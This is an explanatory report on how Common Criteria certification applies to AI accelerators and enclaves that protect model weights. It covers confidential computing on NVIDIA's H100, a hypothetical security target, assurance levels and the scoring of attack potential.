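# Security Certification of AI Accelerators and Enclaves That Hold Model Weights

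## Model weights in use and what a security certificate states

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer's safeguards and without paying for the training. The American policy research organisation RAND (2024) cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimated that someone who already has the weights could run such a model for under half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments).

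Developers can encrypt weights on a disk and on a network link, but a chip normally has to decrypt them to compute with them. Methods for calculating on encrypted numbers exist, but they are not yet mature enough for large models, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the AI security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic. Weights are therefore most exposed while a chip is using them. Makers of processors and AI accelerators (chips, such as GPUs, built for the arithmetic of AI models) now sell hardware meant to protect weights during use.

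A buyer cannot open the chip and check its security, so security certification serves as a substitute. An independent laboratory examines a product against a written specification, and an authority reviews the laboratory's work and issues a certificate. The main international standard for this is Common Criteria, also published as ISO/IEC 15408.

### The path of the weights through a server

At rest, the weights of a large model are a file that can run to terabytes, typically encrypted in cloud storage. The key is held separately in a key management system, which decrypts only for callers its policy allows. A thief who copies the encrypted file cannot read it, but can keep it in case the key leaks later. Unless the developer trained the model inside protected hardware, the finished weights were unencrypted on its own storage at first. That copy may still exist, and protections applied later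 do not cover it.

On an ordinary server, a program on the main processor (CPU) fetches the encrypted weights, obtains the key and decrypts them into main memory. The operating system's kernel and the hypervisor, the software that divides one machine among several virtual machines, can read them there. Through the hypervisor, so can the cloud operator's administrators and anyone who has taken over an administrator's account. A person standing at the machine can try to read the memory chips directly. The program then copies the decrypted weights across the server's internal bus into the accelerator's own memory. An attacker may get them by tapping the bus, switching on the accelerator's debugging functions or loading a second program onto it. Large models usually occupy several accelerators, so the links between them are exposed as well.

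Confidential computing reduces the number of people who can read the weights on their way to the accelerator. It uses a trusted execution environment (TEE), or enclave, a hardware-isolated area meant to stop the rest of the machine, including its operator's software, from reading or altering the code and data inside. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe several ways to load weights into an accelerator with this protection. In the most restrictive, only the accelerator can obtain the key, so the CPU passes on data it cannot read, and the accelerator is the only place on the server where the weights are unencrypted. Alternatively, an enclave on the CPU decrypts the weights and re-encrypts them for a private channel to the accelerator, which decrypts them again. The weights are then unencrypted in two places, and the owner must trust both pieces of hardware. If an accelerator has no confidential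 computing features, engineers can attach it to the CPU's enclave, but the weights then cross the bus unencrypted, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic acknowledge that this is "not airtight".

All of these routes end with an unencrypted copy of the weights in the accelerator. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) ask for tamper protection around the compute cores and the accelerator memory where data is unencrypted during computation. Their *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a draft standard for defending AI models against the most capable states.

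### Enclaves and remote attestation

Besides isolating memory, an enclave disables debugging functions such as breakpoints and traces, which would otherwise let an outsider watch the computation. Some enclaves, such as Intel SGX enclaves, hold a single program. Confidential virtual machines, such as those built with Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP, protect an entire operating system and the programs running on it. The owner can move existing software into one with little change, but has to trust more software, because the operating system is now inside the protected area, along with any flaws it has.

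Isolation is of little use to a model owner who cannot check remotely that it is switched on. Remote attestation provides this check. The hardware signs a statement of what it is and which firmware and software it has loaded, and a remote party verifies the signature. The chain of checks ends at the root of trust, usually fixed code and a secret key that the maker builds into the chip. Nothing else in the machine verifies the root of trust, so everyone who relies on the attestation has to trust it.

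*Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll, 2026), a draft report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes how an owner can make the release of a model's decryption key depend on attestation. The enclave produces a report containing measurements, which are cryptographic fingerprints of the firmware, bootloader, operating system and application code. It signs the report with a key that the processor's manufacturer vouches for. A remote verifier checks the signature and compares the measurements with expected values. The result goes to the relying party, which decides whether to release the decryption key. Its policy may require an approved version of the model, up-to-date firmware and known hardware. If everything matches, the key service encrypts the decryption key so that only this enclave can open it.

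The worked example runs in a TDX virtual machine on Microsoft's Azure cloud. A program in the virtual machine creates a fresh key pair and includes the public key in its attestation request. Intel's attestation service evaluates the evidence and returns a token. A key broker compares the token with its reference values, and the key management system also applies its own policy before releasing the key it holds. In this example Intel makes the processor, runs the attestation service and supplies the key broker (one of the three authors also works there), so the owner has to place much of their trust in one company.

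Attestation establishes which code is running, on which chip and with which firmware, but not whether the chip can withstand an attack. The NIST paper qualifies its claims accordingly. It says the virtual machine's memory is isolated "on a patched and attested platform" and the key stays inside the enclave "under normal operation", a condition that may not hold during an attack.

Certifying the chip would not catch some failures, because they do not involve the hardware. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that anyone allowed to edit the key service's policy can grant themselves decryption rights, and that if an owner forgets to withdraw approval from an old, flawed enclave, an attacker can load it and collect the key. Other failures arise in the part the owner cannot inspect, such as a gap in the memory isolation or a stolen signing key that lets an attacker forge attestations. A hardware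 evaluation can assess the isolation and how well the chip protects its keys, if its scope covers them.

### How a Common Criteria evaluation works

Common Criteria is a shared language for writing security requirements and a method for checking products against them. *Developer intro to CC* (2024), a presentation by the evaluation laboratory atsec, describes its parts. Part 1 contains the general model and vocabulary, Parts 2 and 3 are catalogues of requirements, Part 4 is a generic framework, and Part 5 contains predefined packages. A separate methodology describes the minimum an evaluator must do. Common Criteria (2022) is the scheme's own text of the general model, and ISO/IEC (2026), published in May 2026, is the fifth edition of the parallel international standard.

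An accredited laboratory evaluates the product, and the developer normally pays for the evaluation. A certification body, often a government agency such as Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, oversees the laboratory and issues the certificate.

The developer first defines the target of evaluation (TOE), which is the exact product, version and configuration to be examined. Secura's *Common Criteria for Software and Embedded Products* notes that the target may be only part of a product, which is important for a chip with many subsystems. The developer then writes the security target, the document on which the rest of the evaluation is based. It lists the assets, the threats, the assumptions about the surroundings, and the functions that counter the threats. It also lists functional and assurance requirements. Functional requirements cover what the product must do. For example,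 an enclave might have to encrypt its memory or withhold a key until a check succeeds. Assurance requirements cover what people must do to gain confidence in those functions, such as examining the design, repeating the developer's tests or attempting attacks. The assurance level the developer chooses determines how hard the laboratory must try to break the product.

A protection profile is a reusable set of requirements for a type of product, often written by a group of users, governments and vendors. A security target can claim conformance to a profile. This limits the differences between security targets for similar chips, which makers could otherwise write to favor their own products. *cPP APP SW* (2024), a profile for application software written by such a group, lists both functional and assurance requirements, and a companion document describes how the evaluator should check each function.

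The laboratory first evaluates the security target, mainly to check that the security functions it describes counter the threats the developer has named. It then examines the product, the design documents and the user guidance, tests the functions and looks for vulnerabilities. The certification body reviews the laboratory's detailed technical report, which normally stays confidential. It then issues the certificate with a public certification report and publishes the security target, sometimes in shortened form. Other countries in the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement accept the certificate within limits that Common Criteria's *Certified Products* sets out.

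No one certifies that the product is secure in general. ISO/IEC (2024), a draft of the standard's first part, cautions that an evaluation is meaningful only in the context of the properties examined and the methods used, and advises purchasers to consider whether that context fits their own situation.

*Comparing certificates*, a sec-certs tool that extracts text from certification documents, reproduces a passage on version 7.0 of Cisco's FTD firewall software. According to the passage, clustering, in which several units work as one, was outside the evaluation and was not tested, and certain services are disabled in the evaluated configuration. A company that buys version 7.0 and turns on clustering is therefore running a certified product in a configuration that the laboratory never tested.

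CC Users Forum's *What happens when a certified product changes?* explains that a certificate for version 1.0 of a product does not apply to version 1.0.1. This holds even if the new version only fixes bugs, because Common Criteria (2004) counts the certified product with bug fixes applied as a "changed TOE", and the certificate extends to it only after a further procedure. This is awkward for enclaves because the isolation described in the NIST publication is for a patched platform, while the certificate covers the platform as it was before the patch.

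According to Common Criteria's *Errata / Interpretation for CC:2022*, security targets differ in how far they trust administrators, but typically assume that administrators follow the stated policies at all times. That assumption is reasonable for a firewall that a company runs on its own premises. But a model owner who rents servers may consider the administrator the greatest threat, and needs to find out whether the security target treats the cloud operator as a trusted administrator or as an attacker.

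### What a buyer of protection for weights wants to know

The owner of valuable weights starts with the question of which attackers would fail, rather than with a product version. RAND built its five security levels around that question, using interviews with 32 experts and a list of 38 ways to steal weights. Each level (SL1 to SL5) corresponds to a class of attacker, which RAND grades by operational capacity (OC1 to OC5).

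| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Examples of what RAND's benchmark asks for |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Encryption of stored weights, on a best-effort basis |
| SL2 | OC2: professionals making opportunistic, moderate efforts | Weights only on servers; keys in a key management system |
| SL3 | OC3: crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Software interfaces that make copying the weights difficult |
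| SL4 | OC4: standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | Confidential computing; hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | OC5: the few top-priority operations of the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network |

RAND's wording weakens as the attackers grow stronger. An SL1 system "can likely thwart" its attackers, while for SL5, the top level, RAND asks only that one "could plausibly" claim that the system thwarts most of its attackers' operations. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 out of reach. Thiergart and colleagues have since begun to turn it into a standard. They assume an attacker comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, who spend years on one operation with a budget of up to $1 billion.

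These levels grade an organisation's defences, whereas Common Criteria grades a product. RAND's list of attacks includes bribery, extortion, forgotten copies of the weights and armed break-ins, and RAND stresses that strength against one category does not make up for a gap in another. Even a perfect enclave would not stop most of these attacks. RAND also does not intend its benchmarks as a standard for auditors to certify organisations against.

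The two approaches overlap for certain components. Thiergart and colleagues require encryptors on links between sites to be validated under FIPS 140-3, the US standard for cryptographic modules. Their overview of accelerator security, however, lists functions without specifying a certification scheme. RAND's SL4 similarly sets functional requirements for the enclave, which must resist physical attack, create and keep the key that encrypts the weights, and run only audited, signed code that outputs nothing but the model's responses.

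Buyers are most likely to assume too much about protection against physical attack. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, a short guide, repeats a claim by Vaultody, a custodian of digital assets, that hardware enclaves are tamper-proof against physical access. RAND's 2024 report had found that confidential computing on GPUs offered no such protection, and in March 2026 Thiergart and colleagues still wrote that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks. A certificate does not by itself show that a product resists them. If the developer leaves physical attackers out of the security target, the laboratory has no duty to test against them, and the product can still pass.

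## How a security target sets the boundary of an evaluation

An accelerator's developer writes its security target, and in doing so decides which parts of the product the laboratory evaluates and which attackers it considers. Two certificates for the same chip can therefore give very different assurance that model weights are protected. The effect is easiest to see by writing a security target for a specific machine and then changing one thing at a time.

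NVIDIA's H100 is a suitable example because both NVIDIA and outside researchers have described its confidential mode. NVIDIA publishes overviews but few specifications. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs much of the design from patents, open-source driver code and experiments on a server with eight H100s, so parts of the account are inference.

### The confidential mode of a single GPU

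The H100's confidential mode requires a CPU that can run confidential virtual machines. The owner of the weights works inside one of these virtual machines, and the design treats the rest of the host's software and the administrators who control it as hostile.

NVIDIA burns a private key into fuses in each chip at the factory. According to the NVIDIA white paper *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023), the company keeps the matching public key and destroys all other copies of the private one. NVIDIA also issues a certificate for each key, so a remote party can trace a signature from the chip back to NVIDIA.

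To turn on confidential mode, the host sends the GPU a command and resets it. According to an NVIDIA developer post, the GPU's firmware then erases the GPU's memory and sets up a hardware firewall before enabling PCIe, the bus between the GPU and the processor. Because the owner distrusts the host, which controls whether the mode is turned on, the owner has to use attestation to check that it is on.

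The GPU starts its firmware in stages. Code fixed in the chip starts a small security processor, and each stage checks NVIDIA's signature on the next before running it. The owner can't tell from a valid signature which version is running, because NVIDIA signed the old versions too, so the H100 also measures its firmware. According to Gu and colleagues, the GPU mixes measurements with a secret from the fuses to derive a second key, the attestation key, which signs its reports about itself. Some of the firmware arrives with the driver, which places it in unprotected system memory. The GPU copies it from there and checks the signature.

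The driver inside the confidential virtual machine opens a session with the GPU using SPDM, a standard protocol for authenticating devices and agreeing on keys. The two sides use a Diffie-Hellman exchange, which lets them establish a shared secret over a line that others can read. From this secret they derive keys for particular engines on the chip and particular kinds of traffic. Gu and colleagues list 44 such keys for the H100.

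Before any program uses the GPU, the owner's software requests a signed report from it with 64 measurement records. Verification then follows the same steps as in NIST's example. NVIDIA supplies the reference values and runs the default verifier, an online service that rejects revoked certificates. Owners can also run the check locally, though NVIDIA warns that their information on revoked certificates may then be out of date.

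The weights can then move to the GPU. The processor's hardware stops the GPU from reading the virtual machine's private memory, so software in the virtual machine encrypts the weights and puts them in a shared area called a bounce buffer. The GPU fetches them from there and decrypts them. The host can read the buffer, but the data in it is encrypted. The encryption method, AES-GCM with 256-bit keys, also attaches a tag that reveals any change. Both ends keep a counter, so a message that an attacker records and resends fails the check. NVIDIA measured about 4 gigabytes per second over this route in its early-access release. At that rate, filling an H100's 80 gigabytes of memory takes about 20 seconds.

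The GPU decrypts the weights into a protected region that takes up most of its memory, and the firewall keeps the host out of this region. Once a compute engine has used the region, the hardware stops that engine from reaching memory outside it, and the engines that copy data out encrypt the data on the way. The firewall also hides most of the GPU's control registers. Gu and colleagues tested this by reading the whole 16-megabyte register space from the host, as an attacker there could. In confidential mode, 99.78% of the reads returned zero, but 1,042 fields still returned a value. NVIDIA does not document what most of these fields do, and the researchers asked it why they need to be accessible.

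The weights are unencrypted inside the protected region because, according to Nertney, NVIDIA considers memory in the same package as the chip secure against common physical attack tools. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), which covers a newer generation, describes the weights as encrypted in GPU memory as well. That statement is background to speed measurements, and NVIDIA's documents contradict it for the H100, so a buyer would want it confirmed in a security target before relying on it for any GPU.

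When a program frees memory, the driver sends the GPU signed commands to erase it. When the customer leaves, the host resets the GPU, which blocks access to the memory until the firmware has erased it. The reset also clears the session keys.

Gu and colleagues also looked for leaks between the virtual machine and the GPU. The contents of commands were encrypted, but the headers of the command queues and some task-completion signals were unprotected in shared memory. An attacker on the host could use them to follow the GPU's activity and perhaps to reorder or drop some commands. The researchers report no leak of weights. However, weights travel through CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running programs on its GPUs, and the researchers marked the security of that path as unknown because the relevant parts are closed-source. A Common Criteria laboratory may get the source code if the assurance requirements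 call for it and the software is within the evaluation boundary.

### A hypothetical security target

The following security target is for a fictional accelerator, the X1. The X1 works like an H100 in confidential mode, except that it also has a sensor that triggers the erasure of keys and memory if someone opens the package.

The target of evaluation consists of the X1 chip, the memory in its package, firmware version 1.0 and driver version 1.0. One X1 serves one confidential virtual machine, with every protection switched on. The developer has to specify this configuration because GPUs like the X1 have other modes. The H100, for example, has a developer mode that leaves performance counters running, which an attacker could use to infer what the chip is doing. Under Common Criteria, every configuration that the target's guidance allows must meet all the requirements, so the X1's guidance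 has to forbid the other modes.

The assets are the weights, the keys and the firmware. The weights and private keys must stay secret, and nobody may alter the firmware unnoticed. A threat, in Common Criteria, is a harmful action by some agent on an asset. The X1's security target lists four:

- An attacker who controls the hypervisor reads the weights in GPU memory or on the bus.
- The next customer to rent the same X1 reads weights left in its memory.
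- An attacker installs older firmware, properly signed but with a known flaw, and uses the flaw to get at the keys.
- A technician in the data centre opens the package and reads the memory with probes.

The developer assumes that the processor's enclave keeps the virtual machine private. It also assumes that the owner of the weights runs a verifier elsewhere, which refuses firmware older than 1.0 and releases the decryption key only after a successful attestation. Finally, it assumes that the factory generates the identity keys and puts them into the chips on secure premises.

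The developer uses the threats to derive objectives for the product, which state briefly and in ordinary language what it must achieve. The developer then translates these objectives into functional requirements from the catalogue in Part 2, whose standard wording lets buyers compare security targets. The table uses Common Criteria names, and entries without a final number refer to a whole family of requirements.

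| Threat | Objective for the X1 | Functional requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Hypervisor reads GPU memory | Admit only the confidential virtual machine to protected memory | FDP_ACC.1 (subset access control), FDP_ACF.1 (security attribute-based access control) |
| Hypervisor reads the bus | Encrypt weights between driver and chip | FDP_ITT (internal transfer), FCS_COP.1 (cryptographic operation), FCS_CKM.5 (cryptographic key derivation) |
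| Next customer reads leftovers | Erase memory and session keys before the chip changes hands | FDP_RIP (residual information protection), FCS_CKM.6 (timing and event of cryptographic key destruction) |
| Attacker installs old or altered firmware | Start only signed firmware, report its version truthfully, keep memory locked if a check fails | FCS_COP.1, FDP_DAU (data authentication), FPT_FLS (failure with preservation of a secure state) |
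| Technician opens the package | Detect the opening and erase keys and memory | FPT_PHP.3 (resistance to physical attack) |

The X1 cannot defeat the firmware threat alone. If an attacker installs version 0.9 , the chip checks the signature, finds it valid, starts the firmware and correctly reports "0.9". The attack fails only because the owner's verifier then withholds the key. In this evaluation, the laboratory tests the report but not the verifier, which is part of the surroundings.

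Many Common Criteria requirements contain blanks, called assignments, that the developer must fill in when writing the security target. FPT_PHP.3 has one for the kinds of tampering that the product resists. The X1's developer writes "opening the package". Another developer could list the same requirement but write "attaching a recorder to the PCIe bus", which is a much easier attack to resist. The H100's documented scope includes the second kind of attack but not the first. Nertney counts "basic physical attacks", such as devices that record traffic on a bus, among the threats the H100 addresses, and puts sophisticated physical attacks out of scope. A buyer who sees FPT_PHP.3 listed therefore still has to check how the developer filled in that blank.

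Even this fairly generous security target has a gap, because none of its listed attackers measures the chip's electromagnetic radiation. The X1's developer therefore does not use FPT_EMS, another family described in atsec's *CC 2022 Transition* (2024), which limits emanations that could leak data. Gu and colleagues cite published research on such measurements of NVIDIA GPUs.

### Three changes and the attacks they remove

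Suppose first that the developer adds an assumption that the X1 is in a guarded data centre and only authorised staff can get near it. Common Criteria gives a very similar example of an objective for the surroundings. Keeping the technician away from the chip is now the guards' responsibility, so the developer can delete the objective about opening the package, together with FPT_PHP.3. The laboratory no longer has to open an X1 and probe its memory. The sensor may still be in the chip, but no one has to check that it works. Encryption on the bus stays in the evaluation, because someone who controls the hypervisor can read the bounce buffer without physical access to the machine.

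For a company that runs the X1 in its own building, the assumption may be harmless. A customer who rents the X1 has more reason to object, because the guards and authorised staff work for the cloud operator. The security target then treats the operator's administrators as attackers when they use the hypervisor but as trustworthy when they handle the hardware. This may be reasonable, since physical attacks cost more and are harder to carry out on many machines at once. Even so, the certificate gives the customer no assurance against an operator who is willing to open a server.

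The developer could instead take the original security target and leave out the driver. The motive is obvious, because drivers are large and change often. The chip, its memory and its firmware remain in the target, and the driver becomes part of the surroundings. The table lists FDP_ITT because traffic between driver and chip was internal to the target. That traffic now runs between the X1 and a separate product, so FDP_UCT, the family for confidentiality of transfers to another trusted product, replaces FDP_ITT. The new requirement sounds just as strong, but the laboratory now examines only the X1's end of the connection.

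An evaluation of the chip alone would not cover attacks that exploit a mistake in the driver. The driver negotiates the session secret, holds keys inside the virtual machine and requests the erasure of freed memory. If it wrote weights to the bounce buffer unencrypted, or used the same key and counter value for two different messages, the hypervisor could learn something about the weights even though the chip had worked correctly. Several of the weaknesses that Gu and colleagues found involve queues and signals that the driver and the GPU share, and a chip-only evaluation could miss the driver's part in them. The developer would also have to state whether the target includes the firmware in the driver package. A buyer would expect it to, because the firmware runs on the GPU, but the firmware comes with the driver, which is now outside the target.

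The third change puts the driver back inside the boundary and removes the memory. A developer might justify this by saying that another company makes the memory chips. When the evidence needed to evaluate a third-party part is unavailable, Common Criteria places the part in the surroundings, and the security target includes an objective that it work as intended. The laboratory still tests whether the firewall stops the hypervisor from reaching the memory through the GPU. It does not have to test whether someone can read the memory chips directly, or whether any data remain in them after the X1 orders the data erased. The evaluation therefore no longer covers the technician's attack or part of the protection against the next customer.

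The X1, like the H100, leaves its memory unencrypted, so an evaluation that left the memory out would exclude the one place in the product where the complete weights are readable. If the X1 encrypted everything it wrote to memory and kept the key on the chip, a thief who read the memory would get only encrypted data, and leaving it out would add little risk for the owner of the weights.

The original version already excludes the processor and its enclave, which are treated as part of the surroundings throughout. An attacker who breaks into the confidential virtual machine can get the session keys and use the GPU as its owner would. Gu and colleagues conclude that a compromise of the virtual machine also undermines the GPU's protection, and they cite published attacks on Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP. Even a flawless X1 with a valid certificate would not help in that case. The certificate would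 still be correct, because a working enclave is one of the security target's assumptions.

### What a laboratory can challenge and what it must accept

Common Criteria calls the security problem (the threats, the assumptions and any rules that the user's organisation imposes) "axiomatic", meaning that the evaluation does not cover how the developer arrived at it. If the developer left out the threat of an attack by a technician, the laboratory cannot add it. Evaluators also take the assumptions as true, so if the developer assumes that the data centre has guards, they do not visit to check. A protection profile can narrow the developer's choice of what the security problem includes.

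The developer may make assumptions only about the target's surroundings. The X1's developer cannot assume that the firewall has no gaps, because the evaluation exists to examine claims of that kind. The position of the boundary therefore affects what the laboratory has to examine. Moving the driver outside the target would let the developer assume that the driver never repeats a counter value, a claim the laboratory would otherwise have to examine.

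Evaluators can also object to assumptions that are unrealistic for the type of product and its surroundings. If the X1's developer assumed that only the owner of the weights touches the server, a laboratory could reasonably reject this for a product sold to cloud companies. It would probably accept the assumption that the data centre is guarded, because data centres have guards, but it may well not ask whether those guards are loyal to the customer.

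The laboratory has most power over the security target's logic. Every threat needs at least one objective that addresses it, and every objective for the product needs functional requirements that achieve it. The developer has to justify both links. Suppose the X1's security target kept the threat from the next customer but dropped the objective to erase memory. The evaluator would refuse to pass the document because nothing in it counters that threat. Encryption on the bus would not fix this, since the next customer reads the memory. A security target also can't include a requirement that serves no objective. The developer could therefore satisfy the laboratory by deleting the threat along with the objective, which would leave a consistent document that covers fewer threats.

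Under Common Criteria, a measure counters a threat if it makes the attack impossible or reduces the threat sufficiently, for instance by forcing the attacker to have more skill or equipment. The laboratory can object if the planned testing does not fit the attackers. For example, a security target is inconsistent if it names very capable attackers but asks for little or no vulnerability analysis.

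The target's name can also be challenged. A target may be as small as the cryptographic co-processor of an integrated circuit, so a developer could have just one security block of a GPU evaluated. Common Criteria forbids presenting an evaluation of one part as an evaluation of the whole product, or using a name that hides the absence of major parts or security functions. If the target left out the X1's driver and memory, it could not be called just "X1 accelerator". "X1 processor die with firmware 1.0" would be less misleading, although many buyers would not realise from that name that the driver and memory were missing.

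The objectives for the operational environment are the part of a security target that the buyer must carry out. When an evaluation covers the user guidance, as it normally does, the laboratory checks that the guidance contains all of these objectives, as required. For the original X1, the buyer must run a processor whose enclave is secure, operate a verifier that refuses old firmware, and trust the factory with the keys. A buyer of the version with the guarded data centre must also make sure that the guards are present and trustworthy.

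Common Criteria lets buyers get this confidence by other means. They can choose a separately evaluated product for part of the surroundings, and Common Criteria suggests dealing with malicious administrators by writing penalties into their contracts. Those penalties may deter a dishonest technician, but they are unlikely to deter one who works for a foreign intelligence service, the kind of attacker RAND's SL4 and SL5 are meant for.

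## Assurance levels and the scoring of attacks

The security target also determines how closely the laboratory examines everything inside the boundary. The developer of the X1, the fictional accelerator, could ask for anything from a brief check against the manual to a mathematical proof about parts of the design. Developers often choose a ready-made package of assurance requirements, called an evaluation assurance level (EAL), and sometimes add to it.

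### What each EAL adds

Each of the seven EALs contains the requirements of the level below it or stricter versions of them. The last column of the table gives the level of vulnerability analysis (AVA_VAN), the part of the evaluation in which the laboratory tries to break the product.

| EAL and its name | Design evidence and source code | Testing | AVA_VAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAL1, functionally tested | Basic description of the interfaces | Laboratory tests the product against its description | 1 |
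| EAL2, structurally tested | Security architecture and basic design | Developer supplies its test results, and the laboratory repeats a sample | 2 |
| EAL3, methodically tested and checked | Fuller architectural design | Tests cover the security functions more completely and reach into the design | 2 |
| EAL4, methodically designed, tested and reviewed | Design broken down into modules; source code | As EAL3 | 3 |
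| EAL5, semi-formally designed and tested | Semi-formal design; well-structured internals | Tests reach individual modules | 4 |
| EAL6, semi-formally verified design and tested | Formal model of selected security policies; all code mapped to the design | More rigorous coverage | 5 |
| EAL7, formally verified design and tested | Formal presentation of the high-level design | Tests reach the code itself, and the laboratory repeats all the developer's tests | 5 |

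A laboratory can evaluate a product at EAL1 without the developer's help, using the product as customers receive it. From EAL2 upward, the developer must provide design information and test results. From EAL3 upward, the laboratory also checks how the developer prevents tampering with the product during development.

EAL4 is the first level at which evaluators see source code and, for a chip, the files that define its circuits. The developer must make this material available for all the security functions, but the evaluators may study only part of it. For a GPU like the H100, the material could include the closed-source code that Gu and colleagues could not examine.

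At EAL5 the developer describes the design semi-formally, in a notation with fixed rules. EAL6 adds a formal, mathematical model of selected policies. For the X1, one policy might be that only the confidential virtual machine can read protected memory, and the developer would prove that no sequence of steps in the model breaks it. The proof covers only the model, so the evaluators still have to use design documents and tests to judge whether the behavior of the circuits and firmware matches it. EAL7 extends the formal treatment to the high-level design.

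According to Common Criteria, EAL4 is the highest level likely to be economical for an existing product line. A product at EAL5 was probably designed for that level from the start. EAL7 is practical only for products with a narrow security function that suits formal analysis. The X1's memory firewall might qualify, but a whole accelerator with its driver seems very unlikely to.

A plus sign, as in "EAL4+", means that the developer has added a requirement or replaced one with a stricter version, but it doesn't identify the requirement. One EAL4+ product may have met AVA_VAN.5 instead of AVA_VAN.3, while another may only have added a procedure for handling reported flaws, which no EAL includes. An owner of model weights would learn very different things from the two certificates, and can find out what was added from the list of assurance requirements in the security target. Developers can't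 claim an EAL if they leave out one of its requirements.

### Why a higher EAL does not mean a better-protected product

Suppose one laboratory passes the X1 at EAL2, and another later passes the same version at EAL4. Its firewall, encryption and tamper sensor are the same as before, but a buyer has better grounds for believing that they work, because evaluators have now read the code and looked for subtler mistakes. The functional requirements determine what the functions are, and an EAL contains no functional requirements.

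A high EAL can also cover only a small part of a product. For someone worried about the driver, an X1 certificate that covers only the chip at EAL5 may be less useful than one that covers the whole product at EAL2.

An evaluation can still improve a product indirectly. If the laboratory finds a flaw that an attacker of the chosen strength could exploit, the product fails, so the developer has a strong reason to fix the flaw. EAL5 and EAL6 also require well-structured internals, and EAL6 requires them to be as simple as possible. A developer may have to rewrite code to comply, and simpler code usually contains fewer undetected mistakes.

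### AVA_VAN and the strength of the attacker

For weight theft, the AVA_VAN level is more informative than the EAL because it sets how strong an attacker the product must resist. *CEM:2022* (2022), the Common Criteria evaluation methodology, grades attackers by attack potential, which is roughly the effort they can put into an attack.

| Level | How the evaluators search for weaknesses | Attack potential the product must resist |
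|---|---|---|
| AVA_VAN.1 | Survey of public sources | Basic |
| AVA_VAN.2 | Their own analysis of the design, without a fixed plan | Basic |
| AVA_VAN.3 | Analysis focused on suspicious areas, including source code | Enhanced-Basic |
| AVA_VAN.4 | Planned analysis of all the design evidence | Moderate |
| AVA_VAN.5 | The most demanding form of planned analysis | High |

The evaluators consider ways to bypass the security functions, tamper with them, attack them directly, monitor them, or exploit misuse caused by poor guidance. On the X1, they might look for an engine that can bypass the firewall and reach protected memory, try to predict the device's random numbers, or measure whether the timing of a computation reveals a key. Weaknesses in the encryption algorithm itself are outside the scope of vulnerability analysis.

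The levels also differ in how much published research evaluators should know. At AVA_VAN.1 and 2, the methodology expects them to be familiar with security bulletins and mailing lists, but not with particular conference papers or detailed university theses. From AVA_VAN.3 upward, their search should include these papers and theses. This matters for accelerators because university researchers find many of the attacks on enclaves.

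If an attack needs more effort than the chosen level covers, the product still passes. The laboratory records the weakness as a "residual vulnerability" in its confidential technical report, so a certified accelerator can contain a flaw known to the laboratory but not to the buyer.

### The attack-potential table

When evaluators find an attack that works, they score it on five factors and add up the points:

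attack potential = time + expertise + knowledge + opportunity + equipment

The points below are those of version 3.1 of the methodology, published in 2017. *CEM:2022* uses the same five factors.

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to one day 0; one week 1; two weeks 2; one month 4; two months 7; three months 10; four months 13; five months 15; six months 17; longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; experts in several fields 8 |
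| Knowledge of the product | Public 0; restricted 3; sensitive 7; critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unnecessary or unlimited 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; several kinds of bespoke equipment 9 |

Elapsed time covers the whole effort, from finding the flaw to carrying out the attack. "Restricted" knowledge is what a developer shares with other companies under a non-disclosure agreement, "sensitive" knowledge stays within particular teams, and only a few individuals have "critical" knowledge. Access is "easy" if the attacker needs it for less than a day and needs fewer than ten samples of the product, and "difficult" if the attack takes at least a month of access or at least a hundred samples. Specialised equipment includes power-analysis tools and extensive attack programs, which an attacker can buy or write without undue effort.

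The window of opportunity can also be "none", which rules the attack out regardless of the other factors. *CEM:2022* gives the example of an attack that needs two weeks against a key that changes every week. This rule is less likely to apply to model weights, because a stolen model may stay valuable for much longer than a session key.

| Total | Attack potential needed | AVA_VAN levels the product can still pass |
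|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | None |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | 1 and 2 |
| 14–19 | Moderate | 1 to 3 |
| 20–24 | High | 1 to 4 |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | 1 to 5 |

The lowest-scoring attack decides the result. If evaluators find one attack worth 30 points and another worth 12, the product fails AVA_VAN.3 because of the second. Attackers can often replace one resource with another, for example by buying equipment that saves time, and evaluators score the combination with the lower total.

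Common Criteria states that the points are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for a particular technology. Certification authorities can prescribe a different method. ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), a newer edition of the methodology published in May 2026, revises the instructions for evaluators, so a score should always be given with the edition used. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3 (2026), a standards working group, has a project on applying attack potential to deep learning technology. Its title suggests that the project covers the learning technology itself, not the chips that run it.

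### A software attack on the X1

Suppose an attacker controls the hypervisor on a server with an X1. The X1's firewall lets the host read and write some control registers. The attacker finds a sequence of writes to these registers that makes a copy engine send weights to shared memory unencrypted.

The attacker buys an X1 to practise on. Finding the flaw and building the attack takes between one and two months (7 points) and requires an expert in GPU firmware (6) but only public information (0). The final attack needs less than a day on the victim's server (1). The attacker also writes an extensive program to test thousands of register sequences, which counts as specialised equipment (4).

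7 + 6 + 0 + 1 + 4 = 18

An 18-point attack requires Moderate attack potential. If it is the easiest attack, the X1 passes AVA_VAN.3 and fails AVA_VAN.4. A buyer who sees an EAL4 certificate would probably not guess that one expert could steal the weights after less than two months' work. The score includes no points for taking over the hypervisor, because the security target assumes that the attacker already controls it, as a dishonest cloud operator would.

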